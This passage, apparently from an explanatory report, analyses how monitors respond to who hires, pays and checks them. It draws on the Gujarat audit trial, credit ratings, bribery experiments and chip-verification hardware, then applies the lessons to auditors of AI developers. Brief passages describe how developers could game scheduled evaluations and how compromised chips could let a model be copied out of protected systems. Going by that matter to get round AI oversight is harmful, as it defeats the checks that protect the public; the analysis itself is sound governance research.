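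### Auditors chosen by the plants

From 1996, a court order required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid a certified private firm, which was supposed to visit three times a year and measure the pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years running, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But hardly anybody checked their work, and a reputation for leniency helped an auditor find customers.

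Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (480 dollars) for an audit. Most of the plants made textiles, and Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. At the prices plants paid, some auditors were probably inventing readings without taking samples.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers changed the audit rules for about half of them, chosen at random. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random, so the plant could not choose or dismiss it, and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings without warning, typically ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings received 52,500 rupees per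 audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Paying for accuracy avoids a problem in the running example, where a reward large enough to stop a monitor from hiding violations can tempt it to invent them. Auditors in Gujarat earned extra for matching a second measurement, not for finding violations. The scoring formula averaged the differences across pollutants, though, so a reading that was too high could offset one that was too low. Like Rahman's planted violations, the repeat readings also give the monitor a reason to check, because pollution varies unpredictably and an auditor who hasn't measured it can't guess which answer will match.

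Late in the second year, the colleges also measured pollution at a sample of the plants that still hired their own auditors. The table, calculated from Duflo and colleagues' regression results, compares the two groups.

| | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Readings above the legal limit, according to the colleges | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Readings above the legal limit, according to the auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |
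| Auditors' figure as a share of the colleges' figure | 35% | 86% |

The last row is a rough estimate of the detection probability, p. It assumes that auditors almost never reported a violation where there was none.

False readings clustered just below the limit. For particles in chimney gases, auditors hired by the plants put 73 percent of readings between three quarters of the limit and the limit, and only 7 percent above it. The colleges found 19 percent of readings in that band and 59 percent above the limit. With assigned auditors, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent across all pollutants, but these auditors still put 39 percent of particle readings in the band, where the colleges found 14 percent.

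In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. These firms reported more violations at plants that had not chosen them than at plants that had, so better auditors did not cause the improvement.

### Which plants cleaned up

About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured emissions again. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with assigned auditors (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution. Because the plants that cleaned up were mostly those far above the legal limit, the share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

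The regulator's penalties can explain this. When its own inspectors found a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in fewer than 10 percent of cases. For readings more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70 percent. Honest reports raised p for every violator, but the penalty F was large only for the worst ones, so only they had much to gain by polluting less.

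In a model with a fixed enforcer, the deterrence condition correctly identifies which plants would respond, given the two detection probabilities and the penalties for each degree of violation. But a modeller who took the detection probability p from the rule book, with its three visits a year and its threat of decertification, would have expected nearly every violation to be detected. The law, the penalties and the auditors' certificates stayed the same while p rose from about 0.35 to 0.86, so explaining the rise requires a model in which auditors respond to who hires, pays and checks them.

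The trial fits Tsebelis's advice to change the monitor's payoffs instead of the penalty, because pollution fell while penalties stayed the same. It does not test his claim that heavier penalties have no lasting effect on violations. If anything, the response of the most heavily punished plants suggests that penalties matter once something makes the monitor do its job. The repeat readings did this, much as a commitment to inspect does in the running example.

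The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the trial cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, which suggests that accuracy pay had its own effect, but this comparison is over time and not randomised. The higher fee alone probably did little. It gave auditors about 21,000 rupees more per plant, but they spent about 26,000 more on taking samples and having them analysed. Duflo and colleagues expect that auditors would have pocketed extra pay if nobody had checked their work. They cite Di Tella and Schargrodsky's study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, which found that higher wages reduced corruption only when audits were reasonably likely.

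The evidence on pollution is weaker than the evidence on reporting. The estimated fall in pollution depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and it shrinks from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations when the most extreme 1 percent of readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues argue that those readings are genuine, because the plants had records of violations. About 30 percent of plants filed no audit in a given year, and some of the dirtiest seem to have avoided bad reports this way. Among the plants that did file, the fall in pollution was smaller and not statistically significant.

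Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought $7,300 in benefits from lower pollution. They warned that two years may be too short to show whether the colleges would eventually collude with the auditors, which would again leave the auditors without an independent check.

The regulator adopted much of the design. It issued new guidelines in 2015 that require random assignment, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. 3ie, which supported the trial, adds that the scheme includes fixed fees and repeat checks by academic auditors.

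### When borrowers began to pay for their ratings

A credit rating agency is also a monitor. It judges how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds, and investors and regulators rely on that judgment. Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, while Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) uses this difference to test whether ratings depended on who paid for them.

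"Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?" compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Before S&P switched to charging issuers, its ratings were lower than Moody's. Afterwards they rose until the difference disappeared. Because both agencies rated the same bonds, a general improvement in borrowers' finances can't explain why the gap closed.

S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20 percent of a rating category, which lowered a bond's interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points and saved the average issuer 51,000 dollars a year at 1974 prices. The ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring S&P higher fees, or whose issuers had more to gain from a higher rating. In the theory of bribes, these are the cases in which a side deal is worth most to the two parties. But the ratings could rise without anyone offering S&P a bribe,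 because the companies it rated were now its customers.

The switch was not random, and it happened at only one agency. The comparison also doesn't show which ratings were more accurate, because S&P might have been too strict before 1974. But that strictness would not explain why the ratings rose only where S&P or the issuer had more at stake.

Later work supports the same conclusion. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies by an agency paid by issuers and one paid by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business to lose.

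Charging investors does not remove the conflict, though. Some investors, such as insurers, must hold more capital against bonds with lower ratings, so they may want a generous rating on a risky bond that pays a high return. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that the Egan-Jones Rating Company, which investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Both findings fit a model in which the monitor favours whoever pays it, whereas in a model with a fixed enforcer, who pays makes no difference.

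### Does competition keep raters honest?

*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) used the growth of a third agency, Fitch, to test whether competition improves ratings, as regulators have often hoped. (Bo Becker is not the Gary Becker of the theory of punishment.) In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Its growth varied between industries, so Becker and Milbourn could compare S&P's and Moody's ratings in industries where Fitch had a large share of ratings with those where it had a small one.

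Where Fitch's share was higher, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings were less closely related to the interest rates investors demanded. S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting default. In one calculation, when Fitch's share was low, companies S&P rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safe, but only 2.2 times as likely when Fitch's share was high.

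Becker and Milbourn suggest that the prospect of future profits keeps a rating agency honest, and that competition reduces those profits. Dixit's intermediary also has too little incentive to stay honest when his fee is too small. Defaults are rare and can come years after a rating, so an agency that inflates its ratings may keep its reputation for a long time.

Fitch may instead have grown fastest in industries whose ratings were already becoming less reliable for some other reason. Becker and Milbourn checked this in several ways. Accounting figures predicted default just as well where Fitch was strong, so default had not become harder to predict there. They also estimated Fitch's later growth from its market share in 1995, which later events could not have influenced. Their results held, but Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) dispute them in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* They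 re-examined Fitch's rise to test whether competition inflates ratings or agencies protect their reputations. After controlling for unobserved differences between industries, they found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings.

Hung, Kraft and colleagues (2022) studied ratings around the world in *How Rating Agencies' Market Power Affects Credit Rating Standards* and concluded that the big agencies' market power may tighten their standards, because these agencies have a more valuable reputation to protect. They caution that dominance may also produce more false warnings and discourage innovation. The evidence therefore doesn't settle whether more competition makes ratings worse, but it gives little support to the idea that competition alone will improve them. Companies that issue bonds want high ratings, unlike the merchants at the Champagne fairs, who wanted impartial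 courts when they chose between them.

### An enforcer that people can hire

Laboratory experiments can vary an enforcer's powers while holding everything else constant. In *Gun for hire*, Andreoni and Gee (2012) had 192 people play a cooperation game in groups of four. Each player received five tokens per round. A token was worth 3 dollars to a player who kept it, or 2 dollars to each of the four players if it was put into a common fund. A player therefore earned 1 dollar more by keeping a token than by contributing it, but this reduced the group's total earnings by 5 dollars. Players knew they would be paid for only one randomly chosen round.

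The enforcer was a computer program that punished only the lowest contributor, by just enough to leave that player 3 dollars worse off than the second lowest. If the players contributed 5, 5, 4 and 2 tokens, for example, the player who gave 2 would have kept two more tokens than the player who gave 4 and be 6 dollars ahead, so the program would take away 9 dollars. Players who tied for the lowest contribution were all penalized, unless everyone had contributed all five tokens. Each player therefore had a reason to give more than somebody else, and the only equilibrium was for all four to contribute everything.

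In one version, the experimenters imposed the program on every group. In another, a group could hire it if its members raised 2 dollars between them. In a third, there was no program, but players could pay 1 dollar to punish another player by taking 3 dollars from them. The table gives averages per player per round, and earnings are net of hiring and punishment costs.

| Arrangement | Tokens contributed (out of 5) | Earnings |
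|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 1.56 | $23.82 |
| Program imposed | 4.57 | $37.28 |
| Groups may hire the program | 4.16 | $35.44 |
| Same version, rounds when a group hired it | 4.74 | $38.12 |
| Same version, rounds when a group did not | 0.71 | $19.55 |
| Players punish one another | 4.11 | $30.69 |

Groups hired the program 85 percent of the time and usually paid more than they had to. This supports the argument that competitors in a prisoner's dilemma may want an enforcer. It also shows that a light penalty can be enough if it always falls on the worst offender, although the program must rank the players correctly.

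A fixed-enforcer model predicts these results well because the program is a fixed enforcer that cannot shirk or take bribes. The players decide only whether to have it, so the experiment is evidence of demand for an incorruptible enforcer but does not show how to get one.

The last row is harder to reconcile with a model of purely selfish enforcers. Players punished one another a good deal, and contributions were almost as high as in the groups that could hire the program, though the costs were much higher, at $5.86 per player per round compared with $1.35. The experimenters reshuffled the groups after every round, so a player who paid to punish somebody could not expect to benefit later. Selfish players would therefore never punish, and knowing this, nobody would contribute. In a further version, players could both hire the program and punish one another, and they largely stopped punishing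 others themselves once their group had hired it.

The experiment had only three or four sessions for each arrangement, so small differences between the arrangements mean little. The increase in contributions when the program was introduced is large enough to be meaningful despite the small number of sessions.

### A leader who can take bribes

Muthukrishna (2018), in *Corruption, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Prosocial Institutions*, describes an experiment with a human enforcer. He and three colleagues recruited 274 people in Canada, who played in groups of four to seven. Each player divided ten points between a private account and a common pool. Each round, the software randomly picked one player as the leader, who could use tax money to punish the others. In the bribery version, players could also offer points to the leader, who then chose, for each player, to accept the offer, punish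 or do nothing.

The researchers varied the leader's power, so that each point of tax spent on punishment took either one or three points from the offender. They also varied the return on the pool, so that each point in it brought every member, including the leader, either 0.3 or 0.6 points. A leader gains more from a point received in full as a bribe than from a point in the pool, so a selfish leader would rather punish people for not paying bribes than for not contributing.

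Allowing bribes lowered contributions by 25 percent. When bribes were impossible, stronger leaders raised contributions, as the deterrence condition implies. When bribes were possible and the pool had a low return, groups with stronger leaders contributed less. The odds of accepting a bribe were about twice as high for strong leaders as for weak ones.

This is the clearest case in which a fixed-enforcer model would have misled a designer. The model correctly predicts the effect of tripling the penalty when leaders can't take bribes, but it gets the direction of the effect wrong in some groups where they can. This fits the running example, in which a heavier penalty makes the developer willing to pay a larger bribe.

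Muthukrishna and his colleagues also tried transparency as a remedy. In one version, everybody could see how much the leader had contributed, and in another they could also see every bribe and the leader's response. Both raised contributions when leaders were strong or the pool had a high return, though not to the level without bribery. When leaders were weak and the return was low, showing the leader's contribution reduced other players' contributions further, and showing everything had no effect. Muthukrishna's explanation is that players see what others are doing, so if most leaders take bribes and contribute little, players learn that this is normal.

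Payoffs explained only part of the leaders' behaviour. Leaders who had lived in more corrupt countries were more likely to accept bribes, while those whose families came from such countries were less likely to. The average age in the sample was 21, and the researchers suggest that norms learned early in life may persist in a new setting.

The design was also unusually favourable to corruption. A new leader took over in each round, so nobody could build a reputation or lose future income by taking a bribe, and no higher authority could discover the bribe. The results therefore provide little evidence about monitors who have long careers or who face a second check, as the auditors in Gujarat did.

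### Smokestacks, bonds and AI systems

The reform in Gujarat worked because a second team could repeat the first team's measurement. Two competent teams measuring particles in chimney gases with the same equipment should get similar readings a few days apart. Some tests of AI systems can be repeated in the same way, such as running a fixed set of questions on a stored copy of a model. Others depend on an expert's judgment of whether a developer has looked hard enough for dangerous behaviour. A second expert may honestly disagree, so paying experts for accuracy, as measured by their agreement, could penalise the more careful of the two.

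Even in Gujarat, the plants knew when auditors would visit and could run their pollution-control equipment for the day. A developer could likewise prepare for a scheduled evaluation. Surprise repeat checks reduce this problem only if the developer can't quickly change what the checks would measure.

Random assignment also needs a supply of interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had dozens of certified firms and more offers of work than places in the trial. Few organisations have the staff and computing power to test the most advanced AI systems, and learning how a developer works takes time. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor must first learn how a client works, but these also make side deals easier.

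Credit ratings are closer to AI evaluations because a few agencies issue most ratings, they judge a risk that may not materialise for years, and the companies they rate pay them. The evidence on who pays is therefore more likely to apply to AI evaluations than the size of the improvement in Gujarat. Bonds default often enough for researchers to check past ratings against defaults. No such record exists for a catastrophe that has never happened, so an AI evaluator assessing that risk could be too lenient for years without anybody being able to prove it.

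The plants in Gujarat responded to honest reports only where a regulator was likely to act on them. Plants slightly above the limit had little to fear and did not measurably change, although their auditors had become more truthful. AI developers would similarly have little to fear from accurate published evaluations if nobody had the power, or the will, to penalise them.

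## What are the arguments for and against treating the monitor as a player?

The trial in Gujarat and the bribery experiment in Canada both exposed errors in models with a fixed enforcer. But to make the monitor a player, a modeller has to guess what it gains and loses by inspecting, reporting and taking bribes, and a bad guess can mislead as much as a wrong detection probability. Economists and legal scholars have debated the choice mostly for ordinary laws.

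### Ink on paper

*The Republic of Beliefs* (Basu, 2018) illustrates the standard approach with a coal mine that earns R and costs C to run. If a new law bans mining, an owner who ignores the ban pays a fine F with probability p, so the owner closes the mine if R − C − pF is zero or less, which is the deterrence condition again. Basu objects that the ban is only ink on paper. When Germany imposed a speed limit on its motorways during the 1973 oil crisis, drivers slowed down because they expected the police to act, and the standard approach doesn't explain why the police would. Odorović's (2020) review of Basu's book quotes Basu's description of the enforcers in such models as "robots who will automatically do what the law asks them to do".

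Mailath, Morris and Postlewaite (2016), in *Laws and Authority*, developed the objection into a general argument:

1. The payoffs in a small game depend on people outside it. A prisoner who confesses spends longer in jail only because a judge orders it and guards carry out the order.
2. Imagine one enormous game that includes everybody and every action anybody could physically take. Mailath and colleagues call it the "Game of Life".
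3. A new law adds no actions to this game and removes none. The judge could order the same sentence without a law, and the guards could ignore the order despite one.
4. If people care only about physical outcomes, and the law gives them no new information, every combination of actions has the same payoffs with or without the law. The equilibria are therefore also the same.
5. A law can then change behaviour only by changing what people expect of one another, and so which equilibrium they reach.

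People's behaviour does sometimes differ from the law in this way. Connecticut banned contraceptives for many years, but shops sold them openly and no official intervened. In California, people kept applying Mexican law long after the United States had taken the territory.

Basu illustrates the argument with two citizens in a prisoner's dilemma and an officer who chooses whether to enforce the law.

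| Citizens' choices | Officer idle | Officer enforces |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | Citizens 7 each, officer 0 | Citizens 7 each, officer 1 |
| One cheats | Cheat 8, victim 1, officer 2 | Cheat 6, victim 1, officer 1 |
| Both cheat | Citizens 2 each, officer 2 | Citizens 0 each, officer 1 |

If the officer is idle, both citizens cheat, and if the officer enforces, both cooperate. In either case the officer prefers to continue, so both situations are equilibria. The law's role is to lead everybody to expect the cooperative one.

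Some laboratory evidence supports this. In *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, McAdams and Nadler had people play a game with conflicting interests and more than one equilibrium. When a third party's message highlighted one equilibrium, the players tended to reach it, even if the message was openly chosen at random. A message alone could not stop developers from rushing in the two-developer game, where "both rush" is the only equilibrium. Somebody outside the game would have to treat rushers differently because of the message.

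However, the officer in Basu's example has odd payoffs. He prefers to enforce when nobody cheats and to be idle when somebody does, the reverse of the monitor in the running example. If he could see the citizens' choices first, he would ignore any cheating, because he would get 2 for being idle and only 1 for enforcing. Both citizens would then cheat, and the good equilibrium would disappear.

Odorović also argues that a law must change payoffs. If superiors punish officers who ignore offences, an officer's payoffs should include that punishment, and it is hard to see why superiors would punish him if there were no law. Mailath and colleagues treat the superiors as players too, who could punish him without a law. But the superiors are unlikely to coordinate on doing so unless a law sets their expectations, so much of this disagreement is about whether to describe the effect as a change in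 payoffs or in beliefs. Basu, like Mailath and colleagues, accepts that a law can change payoffs directly if people feel guilty about breaking it.

Dasgupta and Radoniqi (2021), in *Republic of Beliefs*, tested the importance of expectations with 288 students in Kosovo. Some played officials who could demand a bribe for a service the citizen was entitled to. Officials demanded bribes less often when the rules fined only the official and returned the citizen's money than when the rules fined both. In another version, under the same rules, the official could pay a judge, who could then reduce the chance that the bribe was discovered. Demands rose to about their original level, although the judge kept the payment whatever he decided.

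The judge had no financial reason to prefer either decision, so no one could have predicted the result from payoffs alone. Dasgupta and Radoniqi attribute it to the students' low expectations of Kosovo's courts. But they ran only two sessions of each version and had no comparison group from a country with trusted courts.

In an experiment described in *The behavioural foundations of international anti-bribery laws*, a monitor's presence greatly reduced bribery, although participants misjudged how often monitors would impose penalties. Their misjudgment is a problem for both kinds of model, because players in an equilibrium are supposed to predict one another correctly.

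### When the rules can stay fixed

Greif and Kingston accept that taking rules as given is adequate for some purposes. A researcher studying trade in a country with reliable courts doesn't need to explain the judges' motives every time. But a model that takes rules as given should base them on what enforcers do. Greif and Kingston observe that the speed limit on Massachusetts highways is 65 miles per hour, and that the police sometimes stop drivers at 85 but never at 68. A model with a fixed enforcer could predict speeds well if it used the limit the police apply, but it could not explain that limit or predict how it would change if the legal limit fell to 55.

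Shepsle (2016), in *The Rules of the Game*, gives another reason to start with fixed rules. People have to know what would happen under each set of rules before they can choose sensibly between them, so even a theory in which people choose the rules first needs to work out what happens when the rules are fixed.

Shepsle concludes from examples in the US Congress that rules constrain a self-governing group until a large enough coalition decides otherwise, which is more likely when the stakes are high. In January 1890, Democrats in the House of Representatives refused to answer the roll call so that too few members would count as present for a valid vote. The Speaker, Thomas Reed, had the doors locked and the silent members recorded as present. No standing rule allowed this, but a majority backed him, and the House added the practice to its rules about two weeks later. A fixed enforcer is therefore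 a safer assumption for routine violations than for the final stage of a race, when the stakes are higher.

### What a fixed enforcer buys

A model with a fixed enforcer requires guessing fewer parameters. In the two-developer game, the modeller needs only the gain from rushing, the detection probability p and the penalty F. Making the monitor a player adds the cost of an inspection and the monitor's loss from a missed violation. Allowing bribes adds the reward for reporting, the sanction for hiding a report and the chance that somebody discovers it.

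But all these unknowns still affect p. The simplification is harmless if somebody has measured p and nothing in the question would change it. In Gujarat, a measured p of about 0.35 was reasonable for predicting the effects of a small change at the plants, but not for predicting what auditors would report once the plants stopped choosing them. A player model can also be useful without exact numbers. In the inspection game, doubling the monitor's loss from a missed violation halves the rate of rushing, whatever the other payoffs are, as long as the mixed equilibrium exists.

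Treating the enforcer as fixed also gives a clear answer to how strong enforcement must be. If the monitor is a player, the required detection rate is the same, but reaching it deters all developers only if they can count on the monitor to maintain it.

The remaining advantage of a fixed enforcer is supposed to be fewer equilibria. A model that allows both perfect enforcement and none predicts little, and many of the self-enforcing arrangements described earlier have this problem. But the basic inspection game has only one equilibrium, even though its monitor is a player, and a model with a fixed enforcer can have several. In an example by Mailath and colleagues, speeding saves a driver inconvenience worth 1 but brings an expected fine of 2x, where x is the share of drivers who obey the limit. The fine depends on x because a speeder is more likely to be caught when few others speed. Everybody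 obeying is an equilibrium because the expected fine is then 2, and everybody speeding is also an equilibrium because the expected fine is then 0, although the police in this model make no choices. A small AI inspectorate could have the same problem if it could investigate one rushing developer but not ten.

A model with several equilibria may also describe the world accurately, since countries with similar laws can have very different levels of compliance. Shepsle warns that a theory that treats rules as equilibria may instead have no equilibrium, because no choice of rules is stable when a majority prefers rule A to B, B to C and C to A.

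### Between a number and a player

Some models combine the two approaches by giving the monitor limited freedom. A monitor that announces its inspection rate and has to keep to it is a player when it chooses the rate and a fixed enforcer afterwards. Assuming that the monitor keeps to its rate is reasonable for an agency whose inspections outsiders can count, but it leaves out the monitor's temptation to skip inspections.

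Another approach is to assume that developers believe the monitor is honest with probability h and otherwise selfish. An honest monitor always inspects, while a selfish one cares only about its payoffs. In the running example, if h is 0.1, selfish monitors inspect one time in six, which brings the overall inspection rate to 0.25, and developers still rush 20 percent of the time. If h is slightly above 0.25, honest monitors are enough to deter all rushing, even though selfish monitors stop inspecting.

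Higher penalties can now reduce rushing permanently, which they could not do when every monitor was selfish. Doubling the penalty from 8 to 16 halves the inspection rate needed to deter rushing to 0.125. When h is 0.2, honest monitors alone provide more inspection than that, so rushing falls from 20 percent to zero. But this result depends on what developers believe, and a selfish monitor that keeps skipping inspections may reveal itself.

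A third possibility is to use a device without discretion. *Designing Incentive Schemes Based on Intervention* (Park and van der Schaar, 2010) models a manager who builds a rule into a device that watches a network's users and responds to what they do. The users know the rule before they act, and the manager cannot change it later.

In their example, two users share a wireless network whose quality falls as traffic rises. With one set of their numbers, quality is 12 minus total traffic, and each user's payoff is its own traffic multiplied by the quality. If nobody intervenes, each user sends 4 units and gets 16. Each would get 18 if both sent 3 units, but either could then raise its payoff to 20.25 by sending 4.5. The device can make this unprofitable by adding traffic of its own whenever a user departs from 3. It needs a capacity of just over half a unit, which it never has to use in equilibrium.

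This result assumes that the device sees every action at once and without error, and that the users reach the equilibrium the manager wants, perhaps because the manager recommends it. Suppose the device adds 12 units, enough to ruin the network completely, whenever either user departs from the target. A user who expects the other to depart will get nothing either way, so it has no reason to follow the target. A bad equilibrium can therefore exist even if the device is perfectly reliable.

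### Who can switch off the device?

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, discuss a comparable device for AI chips. A processor attached to the chip would produce verifiable statements about what the chip has done or will do, and could enforce limits on its use. Such hardware could replace some of an inspector's judgment, but people would still have to design, build and protect it, and update its rules.

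Aarne and Petrie warn that rival blocs of countries may not trust one another's designs. A bloc that supplied the processor could hide a flaw in the licensing mechanism and later use it to restrict another bloc's chips. One proposed solution is to put two processors in each device, one from each bloc, and lock the device if their outputs differ. That protects against a secret flaw in one processor, but either bloc could still lock the device if it could make its own processor fail on command.

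They also propose keeping representatives of each major bloc in the factories, sending chips to randomly chosen testing facilities, and examining about one in every thousand finished devices in detail. If an attacker compromised 1,000 devices, the sample would have a 63 percent chance of including at least one of them. The chance would be about 10 percent for 100 devices and 0.1 percent for a single device. Training a large model in secret would require many compromised chips, but one might be enough to copy a powerful model out of the protected system.

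The designers therefore still need a detection probability, and somebody has to respond when the checks find something. Aarne and Petrie assume that states would deter detectable attacks by retaliating. They also discuss requiring several approvers to agree before the chips' rules can change, which would give each approver power over the rules. Modeling the chip as a fixed enforcer may work well for ordinary use, but the states that can alter or disable it, or decline to retaliate, are players.

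### Can a biased monitor be more believable?

A monitor's own preferences can sometimes make its reports more credible. *Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd, 2003) studies mediators who try to prevent war by telling one side how determined the other is to fight. A party that believes its opponent will fight will reduce its demands, so a neutral mediator who cares only about avoiding war has a strong incentive to say that the opponent will fight even when this is false (Kydd, quoted in Harvard Gazette, *Which side are you on?*, 2002).

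An invented example shows how a mediator's bias can help. A state can settle for 4 or demand 8, and gets 0 if there is a war. A weak opponent fights over the larger demand one time in ten, so demanding 8 yields 7.2 on average. A determined opponent fights eight times in ten, so the same demand yields only 1.6. The mediator knows which opponent the state faces. If it cares only about avoiding war, it will advise settling in both cases, so the state learns nothing from its advice. If it shares the state's interests, it will advise demanding 8 from the weak opponent and settling with the determined one, so the state can believe its advice to settle.

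The mediator doesn't have to be completely partisan. Suppose it loses 10 if there is a war and gains a fraction β of the state's payoff. Against a weak opponent, the larger demand raises the state's payoff by 3.2 but has a 10 percent chance of causing a war, so the mediator is truthful if 3.2β exceeds 1, or β exceeds about 0.31. But the opponent has little reason to trust the mediator, because the favoured state always benefits from seeming determined.

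Mailath and colleagues describe a court with a similar temptation. Prudent drivers obey a speed limit only if enough others do, and only the court knows whether reckless drivers are few or many. If the court announces a limit only when reckless drivers are few, prudent drivers obey it. But if safety is valuable enough, the court also wants prudent drivers to obey when reckless drivers are common. If it always announced the limit, drivers would learn nothing from the announcement about how many are reckless, and with the numbers in the example, prudent drivers would speed.

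A monitor whose only goal is to preserve a safety pact would likewise be tempted to report that everybody is complying. Developer 1 would have more reason to believe an assurance from a monitor that loses when developer 2 cheats developer 1. But if that monitor accused developer 2 of rushing, outsiders would have to ask whether it was trying to hurt a competitor. A biased monitor is therefore better at reassuring the side it favours, but a neutral one is better when a third party imposes penalties based on its findings. The inspectors from rival blocs in Aarne and Petrie's factories could each reassure their own side.

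Neutral mediators can be credible for other reasons. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues argue that mediators from democracies face greater political consequences for lying, because their media are more likely to expose it. *Biased Mediation* presents a model in which the parties accept a mediator whose bias is not too large, but that mediator is only as effective as a neutral one. A mediator's interest in a conflict can also cause harm. *Bias and balance in civil war mediation* notes that mediators with strong interests may want outcomes that suit neither side, so a motive to intervene is not enough to improve results.

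A monitor also needs incentives to stay neutral. Medieval Genoa's two feuding clans agreed to invite an outsider, the podestà, to govern the city. Greif and Kingston explain that he and his family could not take part in Genoese society or politics, and that he had too few soldiers to become a dictator. He also had a reason to keep the clans balanced, since a clan that dominated the city would no longer have needed him.

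### The same reforms under four models

The choice of model matters most when someone wants to change the enforcement system. For example, hiring more monitors helps if each has a fixed chance of detecting a violation. Two independent monitors that each catch a rusher 20 percent of the time would together catch one 36 percent of the time, enough to deter rushing at a penalty of 8.

Now suppose both monitors choose whether to inspect, and each loses 5 only if a rusher escapes them both. In the equilibrium where they behave alike, each inspects about 13 percent of the time, and together they catch a quarter of rushers, the same share as a single monitor. But developers rush 23 percent of the time instead of 20. Some inspections are redundant because the other monitor would have caught the rusher anyway, so inspecting is worthwhile only if developers rush more often.

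The table compares this reform with three others. The two middle columns assume that the penalty exceeds the gain from rushing and that missing a violation is worse for the monitor than carrying out an inspection.

| Reform | Fixed enforcer | Monitor bound to its announced rate | Monitor free to skip inspections | Monitor open to bribes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher penalty | Less rushing if p × F now exceeds the gain | Still no rushing; fewer inspections needed | Same rushing in equilibrium; fewer inspections | Larger bribes; the effect on rushing depends on bargaining |
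| Cheaper inspection | No change unless the modeller raises p | Still no rushing; lower costs | Less rushing | Same temptation to hide what it finds |
| Higher pay for the monitor | No change | No change | No change if pay is flat; less rushing if a missed violation forfeits it | Less bribery if exposure forfeits the pay |
| More monitors | Less rushing if p rises enough | Still no rushing; inspections shared | Same or slightly more rushing | Harder to bribe if they can expose one another, but not if they collude |

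Different columns can describe the same agency at different times. The first column may fit just after a penalty rises, and the third once the agency has adjusted its inspections.

### Choosing between them

Four questions are usually enough to choose a model:

1. **Has somebody measured how often this monitor catches rushers, and would the reform leave its incentives alone?** If both are true, use the measured rate and a fixed enforcer.
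2. **Will the decision that matters come before the monitor can adjust?** If so, a fixed enforcer may still be adequate for that decision, even if it would fail over a longer period.
3. **Can outsiders tell whether the monitor carries out its promised inspections, and make it pay for skipping them?** If they can, treat it as bound to its announced rate. Otherwise, let it choose.
4. **Would a rusher pay more for silence than the monitor expects to lose by staying silent?** If so, include bribery, whatever the answers to the other questions.

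Raising the penalty for rushing can make inspectors more likely to take bribes, because a developer that rushes will pay more for their silence. If a government doubles the penalty because its inspectors have always been honest, it might be overlooking that earlier bribes were too small to be worth taking.

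## What does each choice imply for bodies that oversee AI developers?

The largest American AI developers have promised to hire monitors, but the promise carries no penalty. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Infosecurity Magazine reported, each company agreed to four layers of control:

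1. Internal controls monitor what the company's models can do and whether they behave as intended.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks them as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The National Law Review notes that the Accord is not legally binding and assigns no federal agency to supervise it. The Accord also does not define an independent auditor or require anyone to publish an audit. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the signatories accepted that it may make sense to turn the steps into law later.

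The Accord had no deadlines at first. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the government's AI task force formally adopted a charter in October. On 3 December, the task force agreed on dates with the six companies. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. Reuters quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim to" hold a board committee meeting on compliance by then. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

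An auditor's incentives depend on who selects, pays and can dismiss it, and on who receives its findings. The Accord specifies only who receives the findings. Two arrangements already under way cover more of these points. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms on which Transluce, also a nonprofit, will spend six weeks inside OpenAI.

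| | Accord | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the monitor? | The developer | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves each staff member |
| Who pays? | Not specified | Evaluators should not depend on Anthropic financially | OpenAI pays for computing and equipment, but no fee |
| Who controls access? | Not specified | Anthropic, which grants it voluntarily | OpenAI, which decides on each further request |
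| Who hears the findings? | A board committee | The public | A board committee in full; the public after any redactions |

### The Accord with a fixed auditor

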